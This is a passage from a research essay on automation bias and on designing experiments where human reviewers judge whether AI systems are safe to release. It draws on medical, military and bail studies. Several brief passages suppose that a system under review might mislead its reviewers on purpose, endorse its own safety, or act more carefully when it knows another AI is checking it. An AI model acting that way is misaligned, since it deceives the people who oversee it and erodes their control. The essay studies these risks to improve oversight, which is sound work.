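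The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or read a single line stating an answer. This time, the fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so every figure below shows how often participants followed wrong advice.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
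|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Single line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Single line | No | 19% | 16% |

Feedback protected people from the advisor with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to errors by the one with a good record. After seeing a helpful advisor proved right four times, two-thirds of people gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of people without feedback. The difference of 29 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19. Among people without feedback, the apparent advantage of the unhelpful advisor may be due to chance.

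In the first four discussions of the second experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, people without feedback adopted the helpful advisor's answers 83% of the time and the unhelpful one's 53% of the time. They rejected many false answers, yet followed both advisors equally often on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

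People's prior knowledge also affects what they can detect. The researchers combined data from all four experiments and estimated that true and false answers were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident in their own answer. At 90% confidence, true answers were more persuasive by about 17 percentage points. Reviewers who are unsure about a case are therefore apparently the least able to tell whether advice is wrong, and they are also the most likely to ask for it.

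The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisors. All 263 decision-makers were recruited online and received feedback. Each had either GPT-5 or another participant as an advisor, and the advisor's record was either helpful or mixed. Across all five discussions, people's final answers matched the model's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include discussions in which the advisor and the decision-maker agreed from the start.

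On the fifth question, people adopted a false answer 63% of the time if it came from the model and 33% if it came from a human. For true answers, the rates were 78% and 65%. The gap was wider for false answers, so the model's errors may have been harder to detect. But the model's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisors often knew little about the question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the advisor being an AI.

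Even people who noticed that an advisor was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, those with the unhelpful advisor rated honest error and deliberate instruction as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the advisor was in fact following instructions. If an evaluated system misleads its reviewers on purpose, they may report a bug and continue to consult the system.

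Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, had only five short conversations, and made no safety decisions. Reviewers with more at stake might check more carefully. Still, the results are a strong reason for experimenters not to reveal the correct answer after each case, because doing so teaches participants how reliable the advisor is. Real reviewers seldom get this feedback, since they often learn the outcomes of their decisions late or not at all.

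If participants need to know how reliable the advisor is, the experimenter can state its past record at the start and give no feedback until the end. Feedback can also be a randomly assigned condition, given in a realistic form. For example, some participants could be told, several cases later, which of the systems they approved were unsafe. They would get no feedback on the systems they refused, because refused systems cause no incidents.

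## Automation bias and how to tell it from reasonable trust

Someone who knows that an advisor is usually right has good reason to follow its advice, and will sometimes make a mistake by doing so. The mistake alone doesn't prove that they trusted the advisor too much. Automation bias means giving automated advice too much weight, so an experimenter can detect it only by working out how much weight the advice deserved. Most studies use a simpler measure, which is how often people make mistakes when the automation does.

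### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it. Suppose an independent AI highlights the entries in an agent's log that it rates as risky. A reviewer who refuses a harmless command because the AI highlighted it makes an error of commission, while one who approves a dangerous command because the AI didn't highlight it makes an error of omission.

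The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot who consults the computer because it is quicker than checking the instruments will miss any problem the computer fails to detect.

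Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether an automated aid could make people perform worse than they would without one. They recruited 80 student volunteers to fly a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. Students without the computer did better, and the gap was wide when the computer failed.

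The experiment is good evidence of bias because the other instruments were always correct. A student who followed the computer when it conflicted with them had no good reason to, except perhaps to save effort. In most later studies, the evidence available to participants is ambiguous, so it is harder to say that they should have rejected the advice.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency and anchoring. Complacency is a failure to monitor automation closely enough, usually when other tasks compete for attention. Anchoring is the pull of the first answer or number a person sees, whatever its source. An experimenter can test for anchoring by showing some participants a number they know to be random. If the random number moves estimates as far as the advisor's number does, automation has little to do with the effect.

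Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject automated advice even though it is better than their own judgment. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

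Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on attention. People may follow wrong advice because they never looked at the evidence against it, looked at it but dismissed it, or looked at it without taking it in. Records of which entries participants opened show who never looked, and questioning participants afterwards helps distinguish those who dismissed the evidence from those who didn't take it in.

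### When it is reasonable to follow wrong advice

Suppose that half of all systems are unsafe. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time, on safe and unsafe systems alike, reads a file and thinks the system is unsafe. An independent AI that is right 90% of the time then calls it safe.

Of 1,000 systems, 500 are unsafe. The reviewer sees danger in 350 of these, and the AI calls 35 of the 350 safe. Among the 500 safe systems, the reviewer wrongly sees danger in 150, and the AI calls 135 of those safe. The reviewer and the AI therefore disagree in this way 170 times, and the system is unsafe in 35 of them, or 21%. In general, if h is the reviewer's accuracy and r is the advisor's, and their errors are independent,

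odds that the system is unsafe = odds before any judgment × h / (1 − h) × (1 − r) / r

which here gives 1 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.26 to 1.

The reviewer should therefore change their mind and believe that the system is probably safe. If it turns out to be unsafe, the reviewer had a false belief for good reasons. But the reviewer should still refuse the system if approving an unsafe system is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one, because refusal is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 9%. The AI would have to be right about 96% of the time for its verdict to justify approval despite the reviewer's doubts. If only 5% of systems were unsafe, the same disagreement would leave a 1.3% chance of danger, and approval would be correct.

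An experimenter who records only the decision can't distinguish a wrong belief from a right belief badly acted on. Asking for a probability as well makes the distinction possible. In the example where half of the systems are unsafe, participants might respond in these ways:

| Estimated chance of danger after the advice | Decision | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | Gave the advice too much weight |
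| 21% | Approve | Weighed the advice correctly but ignored the costs |
| 21% | Refuse | Correct belief and correct decision |
| 70% | Refuse | Ignored the advice, but made the correct decision |

Only the participant who says 2% shows automation bias. That estimate would be reasonable if the AI were right about 99% of the time. The participant who says 70% has learned nothing from a good advisor, yet a study that scored only decisions would count that participant's response as a success.

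The advisor's overall accuracy isn't enough to calculate the right answer. An AI that recognises every safe system but misses 20% of unsafe ones is also right 90% of the time when half are unsafe. In the same disagreement, its "safe" verdict would leave a 32% chance that the system was unsafe. The answer also depends on whether the AI and the reviewer make the same errors. If the AI missed only dangers that the reviewer also missed, the reviewer would always be wrong in a disagreement like this.

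Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reasonable trust might also explain this finding, since sensible people would check a consistently accurate aid less often. They would then miss a larger share of its errors, though there would be fewer errors to miss.

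### Doctors with wrong advice

An experiment with radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), showed one of the largest effects of wrong advice. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

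| Experience | Correct category after a correct suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions clearly influenced even the most experienced radiologists, but it is less clear that they were irrational. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate an advisor is, and then sees it get ten out of ten cases right, should expect it to be right about 92% of the time. After that the suggestions were right only 70% of the time, so the experiment had given the radiologists good reason to trust the advice more than it deserved.

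Without unaided readings, we also can't tell how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway, or whether the suggestions did harm overall. If the rates in the table hold for the last 40 images, inexperienced readers categorised about 62% of them correctly and very experienced readers 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70% right.

In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The same people read the same images in both conditions, so this is much better evidence that a missing prompt causes omissions. It still doesn't settle whether the readers were unreasonable, because the researchers had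 chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong, and readers who expected the usual number might sensibly have searched less.

People can be prone to such errors and still do better with the AI. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, while the reading workload was 44% lower with the AI. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with the AI. Experiments that use many wrong suggestions can show how people fail, but their error rates don't predict results with an AI that is rarely wrong.

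Language models raise the same problem in a less structured task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

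Three blinded physicians scored the reasoning, which averaged 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, whose advice they were free to ignore.

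Both groups had access to the model, so the trial compares good advice with bad advice. It can't show whether physicians who received flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done without the model. It also doesn't show that they gave the advice too much weight, because that depends on how reliable they had reason to think it was. A model with serious errors in half its recommendations deserves little trust, but a physician who had used ChatGPT-4o before might reasonably have expected far fewer errors.

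Doctors may also gain little from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have shown algorithm aversion by dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure either.

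### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers handle such advice better than civilians. In 2025 they recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. They compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then heard a recommendation and could change their answer.

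The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. Every participant gave an unaided answer first, so the researchers could see who abandoned a correct answer. For the easier images, where participants could see everything they needed, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, members of the public followed its advice in 18.2% of trials and cadets in 8.3%. The paper's better-known figures of 9.0% and 3.9% are lower because they also count trials in which the AI was right.

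The cadets were misled less often than members of the public, but the public may have had better reason to follow the advisor. Each practice image had only two possible answers, and the public got 52% right while the cadets got 77%. Someone who is almost guessing should follow any advisor that is better than chance. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, but people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets' training may have protected them, but so may whatever led them to apply, or the three more years of experience with AI that people had by the time the cadets were tested.

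The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But these rejections seem to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. About 258 of the 516 trials counted for the cadets should have involved correct advice. If the cadets were as accurate as they were during practice, they would have disagreed with that advice in only about 60 trials, yet the paper counts 229 rejections.

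The human analyst is a useful control. Across all trials, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the public did so 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. The description of testing affected cadets much more: they switched 8.5% of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. Cadets sensibly relied on the only information they had about reliability, though in this experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

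The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Avoiding extra effort may be reasonable if an error has no consequences for the annotator. A favourable attitude is closer to bias if the AI's track record doesn't support it, but researchers can't randomly assign attitudes, and people who like AI may differ in other ways.

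### Controls that separate bias from trust

Experimenters first need to know what people would have decided without the advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted a resident's response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But early-stage residents categorized only 44% of the malignant cases correctly even when the AI's estimate was correct, so some of the errors that matched a wrong suggestion would probably have occurred without the AI.

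Asking participants for an unaided answer first shows who changed their minds after seeing the AI's advice. This works less well for studying omissions, because someone who has already searched a file can no longer skip the search when the AI flags nothing. Omissions are better studied with a separate unaided group, or by having the same people judge the cases with and without the AI, several weeks apart.

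The unaided participants should preferably not have been using the AI in their daily work. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), 19 experienced endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detection aid and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain the decline. But if regular use does weaken unaided performance, a comparison with regular users working alone would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

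The experimenter should also tell some participants that the same advice came from a person. Gaube and colleagues (2021) did this with incorrect medical advice, and Sánchez reports that it impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The physicians' errors therefore seem to reflect how doctors take advice in general. Following the AI more could still be reasonable for participants who believed it was more accurate, so the experimenter should state the same accuracy record for both sources.

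That record should be truthful and cover safe and unsafe cases separately. For example, participants might learn that in past cases the advisor had recognised 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. They couldn't calculate how much to trust the advice from a description like "extensively tested". The researchers can measure each participant's own accuracy on unaided cases and compute what a rational person would believe after each combination of first impression and advice.

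A participant may match the benchmark at one stated reliability by accident, so the experimenter can randomly assign participants to advisors with different true records. For the reviewer who is right 70% of the time and sees danger, the benchmark after a "safe" verdict is as follows.

| Advisor's accuracy | Chance of danger a rational reviewer would report |
|---|---|
| 60% | 61% |
| 75% | 44% |
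| 90% | 21% |
| 97% | 7% |

If the average answer is 20% in every group, people trust the 90% advisor the right amount, the 60% advisor far too much, and the 97% advisor slightly too little. An experiment with only one advisor would have shown only one of these results.

Even a clear departure from the benchmark doesn't necessarily show automation bias, since many people find it difficult to combine probabilities. Comparing the results with those of the group that receives the same advice from a person also helps distinguish these explanations. Automation bias is the better explanation if people give excess weight only to the AI. If they give just as much excess weight to a human advisor with the same record, they have a general problem with advice or arithmetic. The unsafe approvals are real in either case, but the remedy may differ.

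### How well the remedies work

Sánchez suggests that doctors list possible diagnoses themselves before consulting an AI, but says nobody has evaluated how this affects diagnosis. Deciding first should help people notice when the advice contradicts the evidence. It may also make them cling to a wrong answer, as some people may have done in the data Berger and colleagues analysed. To test this remedy, researchers should randomly assign people to see the advice before or after they decide, and count both the wrong advice they reject and the correct warnings they ignore.

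Experimental evidence that making people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Requiring a company's reviewers to sign each approval therefore may not make them more careful.

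In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, under different instructions. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because a person who has learned to doubt advice can question a recommendation when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when an alert is missing. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either type of error, so a second reviewer who sees the same automated display may add little protection.

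The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all completed their 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, so the training evidently didn't make them immune. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

A more specific warning helped in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One randomly chosen group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating, averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95%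 confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9).

Correcting a bias may explain little of the improvement. The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations other models had flagged as doubtful, and even a perfectly rational physician would do better with that information. The trial also combined the traffic light with the general accuracy figure, so we can't tell which helped. An experimenter could separate their effects by giving each to a different group, and by giving a third group a traffic light that only prompts more careful checking on randomly chosen cases.

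Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to choose ineffective remedies, because training and new procedures don't address every cause of such errors. If reviewers overlook a failed backup because the AI's display hides the relevant log entry, telling them to trust the AI less won't help them find it. If they see the entry and correctly conclude that the system is probably safe, but approve it despite a 21% chance of disaster, they need clearer instructions about how serious a miss would be.

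## Random assignment, sample size and a complete design

The effect an experiment measures depends on what the experimenter assigns at random. Randomly assigning each person one advisor for a whole session measures the effect of working with that advisor, including any habits people form. Randomly choosing before each case whether to show advice measures its effect on a single decision, made by someone who has had advice on some earlier cases.

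### What to assign at random

| Random choice | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Which advisor each person has | The effect of working with one advisor throughout |
| Whether advice appears on a given case | The effect of advice on one decision, for people who see it on some other cases |
| Whether the advice on a case is right or wrong | The harm done by wrong advice, apart from the difficulty of the case |
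| Which cases each person judges | The effect of the advisor, without hard cases collecting in one group |
| The order of cases and conditions | The effect of advice, apart from practice and fatigue |

In experiments on advice, the advice is often wrong only when the advisor happens to make a mistake. But an ordinary advisor is wrong mostly on hard cases, where people would make more mistakes anyway. To measure the harm caused by the advice itself, the experimenter needs to prepare both a right and a wrong recommendation for every case and have a computer choose at random which one each participant sees.

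Neglecting the order of conditions can make a result impossible to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which participants judged four health claims with an AI's help and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. The loss of help probably explains much of the decline, but the unaided claims always came last, so fatigue may have contributed. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study that used the opposite order. Hospital clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI input, so practice could make the AI look more helpful than it was. The study's comparison between two ways of displaying the AI's predictions doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the displays at random.

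### One advisor or several

A within-participants design needs far fewer participants because it cancels out most differences between people. Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference between 25% and 35% unsafe approvals, using six unsafe cases per person with each advisor. Under the assumptions below, comparing two advisors requires about 218 people in a between-participants design and about 44 in a within-participants design. The smaller figure assumes that the advisor affects everyone equally and that experience with one advisor doesn't change how people treat the next.

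The second assumption is doubtful for safety decisions. Suppose people approve 35% of unsafe cases with the evaluated system as advisor and 25% with an independent AI. In a crossover design, half of the participants start with the evaluated system and half with the independent AI. If the first group becomes suspicious of all advice, they might approve only 19% of unsafe cases after switching to the independent AI. The average for the independent AI would then be 22%, and the measured difference would be 13 percentage points instead of 10.

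Participants who meet both advisors can also guess the study's purpose more easily than those who meet only one. Someone who reads advice from "the system under review" and then from "an independent AI" may approve less often when the system advises them because the researchers seem to expect it. In either design, the experimenter can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing.

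Within-participants designs are most attractive when participants are expensive. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists and judged that comparing separate groups would reveal only very large effects. In one version of their experiment, each radiologist worked with four combinations of information in random order and never saw the same patient twice. In another, radiologists assessed each patient under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between repetitions so that they would forget their earlier answers. In a third, radiologists always assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it.

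The order had no detectable effect on the quality of diagnoses, though radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average. Seeing them improved diagnoses when the predictions were confident and worsened diagnoses when they were uncertain.

Crossovers with very few people are harder to trust. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes one with 16 clinicians. Nine judged five cases with the AI and then five without it, and the other seven did the reverse. Using both orders can cancel out practice effects, but groups of nine and seven are too small to show whether carry-over was a problem.

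Carry-over matters in practice too, because real reviewers use an advisor for months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over time. They separate four effects. Invented figures for a reviewer's fiftieth case can illustrate them.

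| Advice on the first 49 cases | Advice on the fiftieth | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 30% |
| Never | Yes | 20% |
| Always | Yes | 28% |
| Always | No | 36% |

The immediate effect of advice is a reduction of 10 points. Habituation, the change from getting used to advice, adds back 8 points, so the total effect of constant advice (Wang and Baiocchi's "global effect") is a reduction of 2 points. The skilling effect, the difference between people who lose the advice and people who never had it, is an increase of 6 points here.

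An experiment in which a coin flip decides whether each case comes with advice would miss most of this. If half the exposure causes half of each change, the result would be 24% with advice and 33% without it, a 9-point benefit, although constant use of the advisor brings a benefit of only 2 points. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have assistance, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This design estimates all four effects, but it needs more people than a simple comparison to estimate the global effect with the same precision.

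### Asking for a judgment before the advice

Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice shows who switched afterwards, but it may also change the final decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people who see an AI's recommendation first are faster and more confident, but anchor on it more often. People who must first make a provisional decision rely less on wrong recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports a similar reduction in clinical imaging, and notes that reopening a finished analysis takes extra effort. That effort could also discourage people from accepting a correct warning.

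Timing also matters for less formal advice. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. Summaries that came afterwards often didn't change people's opinions.

But order does not always matter so much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion. In the health-claims study, participants returned after about eight days to judge new claims without the AI. Those who had practised with the evidence first did no better, and possibly did worse, than those who had practised with the AI's answer first. The two kinds of practice also differed, however, in how much feedback people got and whether they could revise their answers.

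Experimenters who want to measure switching should therefore randomly assign only some participants to give a first answer. They should also ask some people in the evidence-alone group to answer twice, because a second look can change a decision without any advice. If 6% switch after a second look and 15% switch after advice, the advice accounts for about 9 percentage points. Other parts of the procedure can also affect decisions. Tsuchiya and Baba made participants select the features the AI had highlighted to prove they had read its explanation, which ordinary users might have skipped.

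The experiment on abstaining advisors by Wolczynski and colleagues shows how to separate the experience of an advisor from the advice used to measure its effect. Participants made eight financial decisions and answered each one before hearing from the AI. On the first two tasks, the advice followed the same rules for everyone. On two randomly chosen tasks from the next four, one group saw the message "No advice available", while the AI advised the other group to choose an alternative that was also sound. On the last two tasks, both groups again received advice by the same rules, and the researchers compared acceptance only on these two.

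Among people who considered themselves experts, 53.3% accepted the later advice if the AI had abstained earlier, and 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the others, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%. Since the later advice was equivalent, the differences must come from what people had been told about the advisor or had experienced with it. The instructions alone probably don't explain them, because self-described experts in the two groups had accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention. Everyone gave a first answer, so the experiment can't measure the effect of asking for one.

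Its exclusions are a weak point. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed 455, after removing those who failed checks for bots, attention or comprehension. They registered these rules in advance, but the comprehension check came after assignment and asked people about their own group's advisor. The final groups had 213 people whose AI always spoke and 242 others. If each group began with about 300, the checks removed 29% of the first and 19% of the second. The remaining groups were similar in expertise, confidence and initial accuracy, but may have differed in something nobody measured, such as how carefully they read. Asking everyone the same comprehension questions before assignment avoids this problem.

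### A judge with and without a risk score

Experiments with invented cases have a correct answer for every decision, but in real cases the correct answer is often unknown. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. A computer calculates a risk score from the person's age and criminal history and recommends either release or cash bail.

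In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, randomisation gave the judge a 50% chance of seeing the score and recommendation. A decision counted as wrong if the judge released someone who went on to commit a new crime, or demanded bail from someone who would have committed none if released without it.

Nobody can observe that last kind of error directly. Some people pay bail and others stay in jail, but researchers can't see what either group would have done if released without bail. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes the researcher can see. A company that refuses to release an AI system has the same problem.

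Random assignment gets around this when the aim is only to compare the judge with and without the score. The share of people who would commit no crime if released should be about the same in both groups. So if the judge correctly releases a larger share with the score, the share needlessly facing bail must be smaller by the same amount:

change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases)

Imai (2025), one of the researchers, gives the counts in a talk of the same title. Without the score, the judge released 705 of 943 people without bail, and 494 of them committed no new crime. With the score, the judge released 705 of 948, and 503 committed none. Correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1% of cases, so needless bail must have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two kinds of error together fell by 1.7 points, but the margin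 of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues' adjusted estimates also show no significant improvement.

The score did influence the judge, who agreed with its recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and 69.9% otherwise.

No group of cases went to the algorithm alone, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation in every case. Where it recommended bail and the judge released the person, they knew what happened next. They did not know what would have happened in the 89 cases where the judge, without seeing the score, demanded bail and the algorithm would have released the person. The judge was right only about those who would have committed crimes if released, so the difference in error rates could shift by 19 points depending on whether all or none of the 89 would have. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible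 results for the algorithm, and used the other group of cases to narrow the range.

Even so, they could conclude that the algorithm alone would demand needless bail more often than the judge. Overall, the evidence favoured the judge if needless bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, and was inconclusive at lower ratios. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the risk score, was also harsher than the judge. These are interim results from about 40% of the enrolled cases.

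The method assumes that showing a judge the score affects what an arrested person does only through the judge's decision, and that scores shown in earlier cases don't affect later ones. The second assumption may not hold, because a judge who sees the score in half of all cases may start to apply its logic in the rest. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests to reduce this risk. An earlier test found no such effect, but according to Wang and Baiocchi, the researchers acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect one.

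A company could use the same method on real requests from an AI agent by randomly choosing when reviewers see an independent AI's recommendation. The company would have to hide this choice from the agent. If the agent behaved more carefully whenever another AI was checking it, the recommendation would affect outcomes without changing any of the reviewers' decisions.

Comparing advised people with the AI alone is useful even when the advice helps them. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a study of melanoma diagnosis in which clinicians saw an AI's advice with explanations. With this advice, the clinicians' performance was 0.071 higher than when they worked unaided, but 0.033 lower than the AI's.

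### A complete design for release decisions

No experiment published by early October 2026 appears to have compared evidence alone, an independent AI and the evaluated system on the same set of safety cases. The following design would make that comparison.

Participants act as reviewers who approve or refuse AI systems for use in a bank. They read a file of test results and transcripts for each system. The experimenter prepares 60 pairs of files. Each pair has a safe version and an unsafe version, which differ only in the fact that determines whether the system is safe. Every participant judges six safe and six unsafe systems in random order, with no two from the same pair.

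A computer assigns each participant to one of three groups. One group sees only the case files, the second also reads advice from an independent AI, and the third sees the files with advice from the system under review. Participants know that the cases are simulations and that a language model plays the system under review, so no label is false. Both advisors receive the same file, argue for recommendations that the experimenter assigns, and write about the same amount. The advice appears with the file, and participants don't give an initial answer before seeing it.

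The experimenter also varies how hard wrong advice is to detect. In the easy version the decisive result is on the first page, and in the hard version the reader has to combine two entries in an appendix. This makes the case itself harder to judge, as well as making the error in the advice harder to detect. The group without advice reads both versions, so its results show how much of any difference between the versions comes from the case.

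Three advisor conditions, two kinds of advice and two levels of detectability would make 12 combinations, but the design has only ten because participants who receive no advice can't receive right or wrong advice. Each participant judges the following numbers of systems.

| | Unsafe, easy | Unsafe, hard | Safe, easy | Safe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Either advisor, right advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
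| Either advisor, wrong advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participants learn at the start that half of the systems are unsafe. Those with an advisor also learn that it correctly judges two thirds of the safe systems and two thirds of the unsafe ones. No participant receives feedback until the end.

The primary outcome is the unsafe approval rate over all six unsafe systems, compared between each pair of groups. The next outcome is the legitimate approval rate, with a limit set in advance on how far it may fall. Hossain and colleagues could not claim that their consequence view kept legitimate approvals within five points of the full log, even though the estimated difference was under two points. Secondary outcomes include participants' estimates of the danger, the time they take, and whether they open the decisive page.

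The two advisors are equally accurate in this experiment, so the averages can hide the practical difference between them. Suppose the experiment produced the invented results below. Suppose also that, outside the experiment, the independent AI wrongly endorses 20% of unsafe systems, while evaluated systems endorse themselves 90% of the time.

| | After right advice | After wrong advice | Average in the experiment | Expected in practice |
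|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | – | – | 35% | 35% |
| Independent AI | 18% | 54% | 30% | 25% |
| Evaluated system | 20% | 50% | 30% | 47% |

All figures are unsafe approval rates. Both advisors appear equally helpful in the experiment, but in practice the independent AI would prevent many unsafe approvals, while the evaluated system would lead to more of them than having no advisor. The last column assumes that people respond to each piece of advice as they did in the experiment, though they might become more sceptical of an advisor with a worse record.

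Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter should publish a plan that fixes the hypotheses, the primary outcome, the number of participants, the statistical model and the rules for exclusion. All comprehension checks come before assignment. After assignment, the experimenter removes only duplicate entries and people who never saw a case because of a technical fault. People who doubt the advisor's identity stay in the sample. The experimenter also reports how many people in each group left early.

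The plan should also set the size of each group. After exclusions, Yan's first 100 submissions included only 16 people who had written standing rules for their agent, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. The primary outcome should include every unsafe case. In Yan's study, the high approval rate among people who had written rules covers only the actions their rules referred to them, so comparing it with another group's rate doesn't show the effect of writing rules.

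### How many people and how many cases

Suppose the true unsafe approval rates are 25% with one advisor and 35% with another. The experimenter wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each group would be

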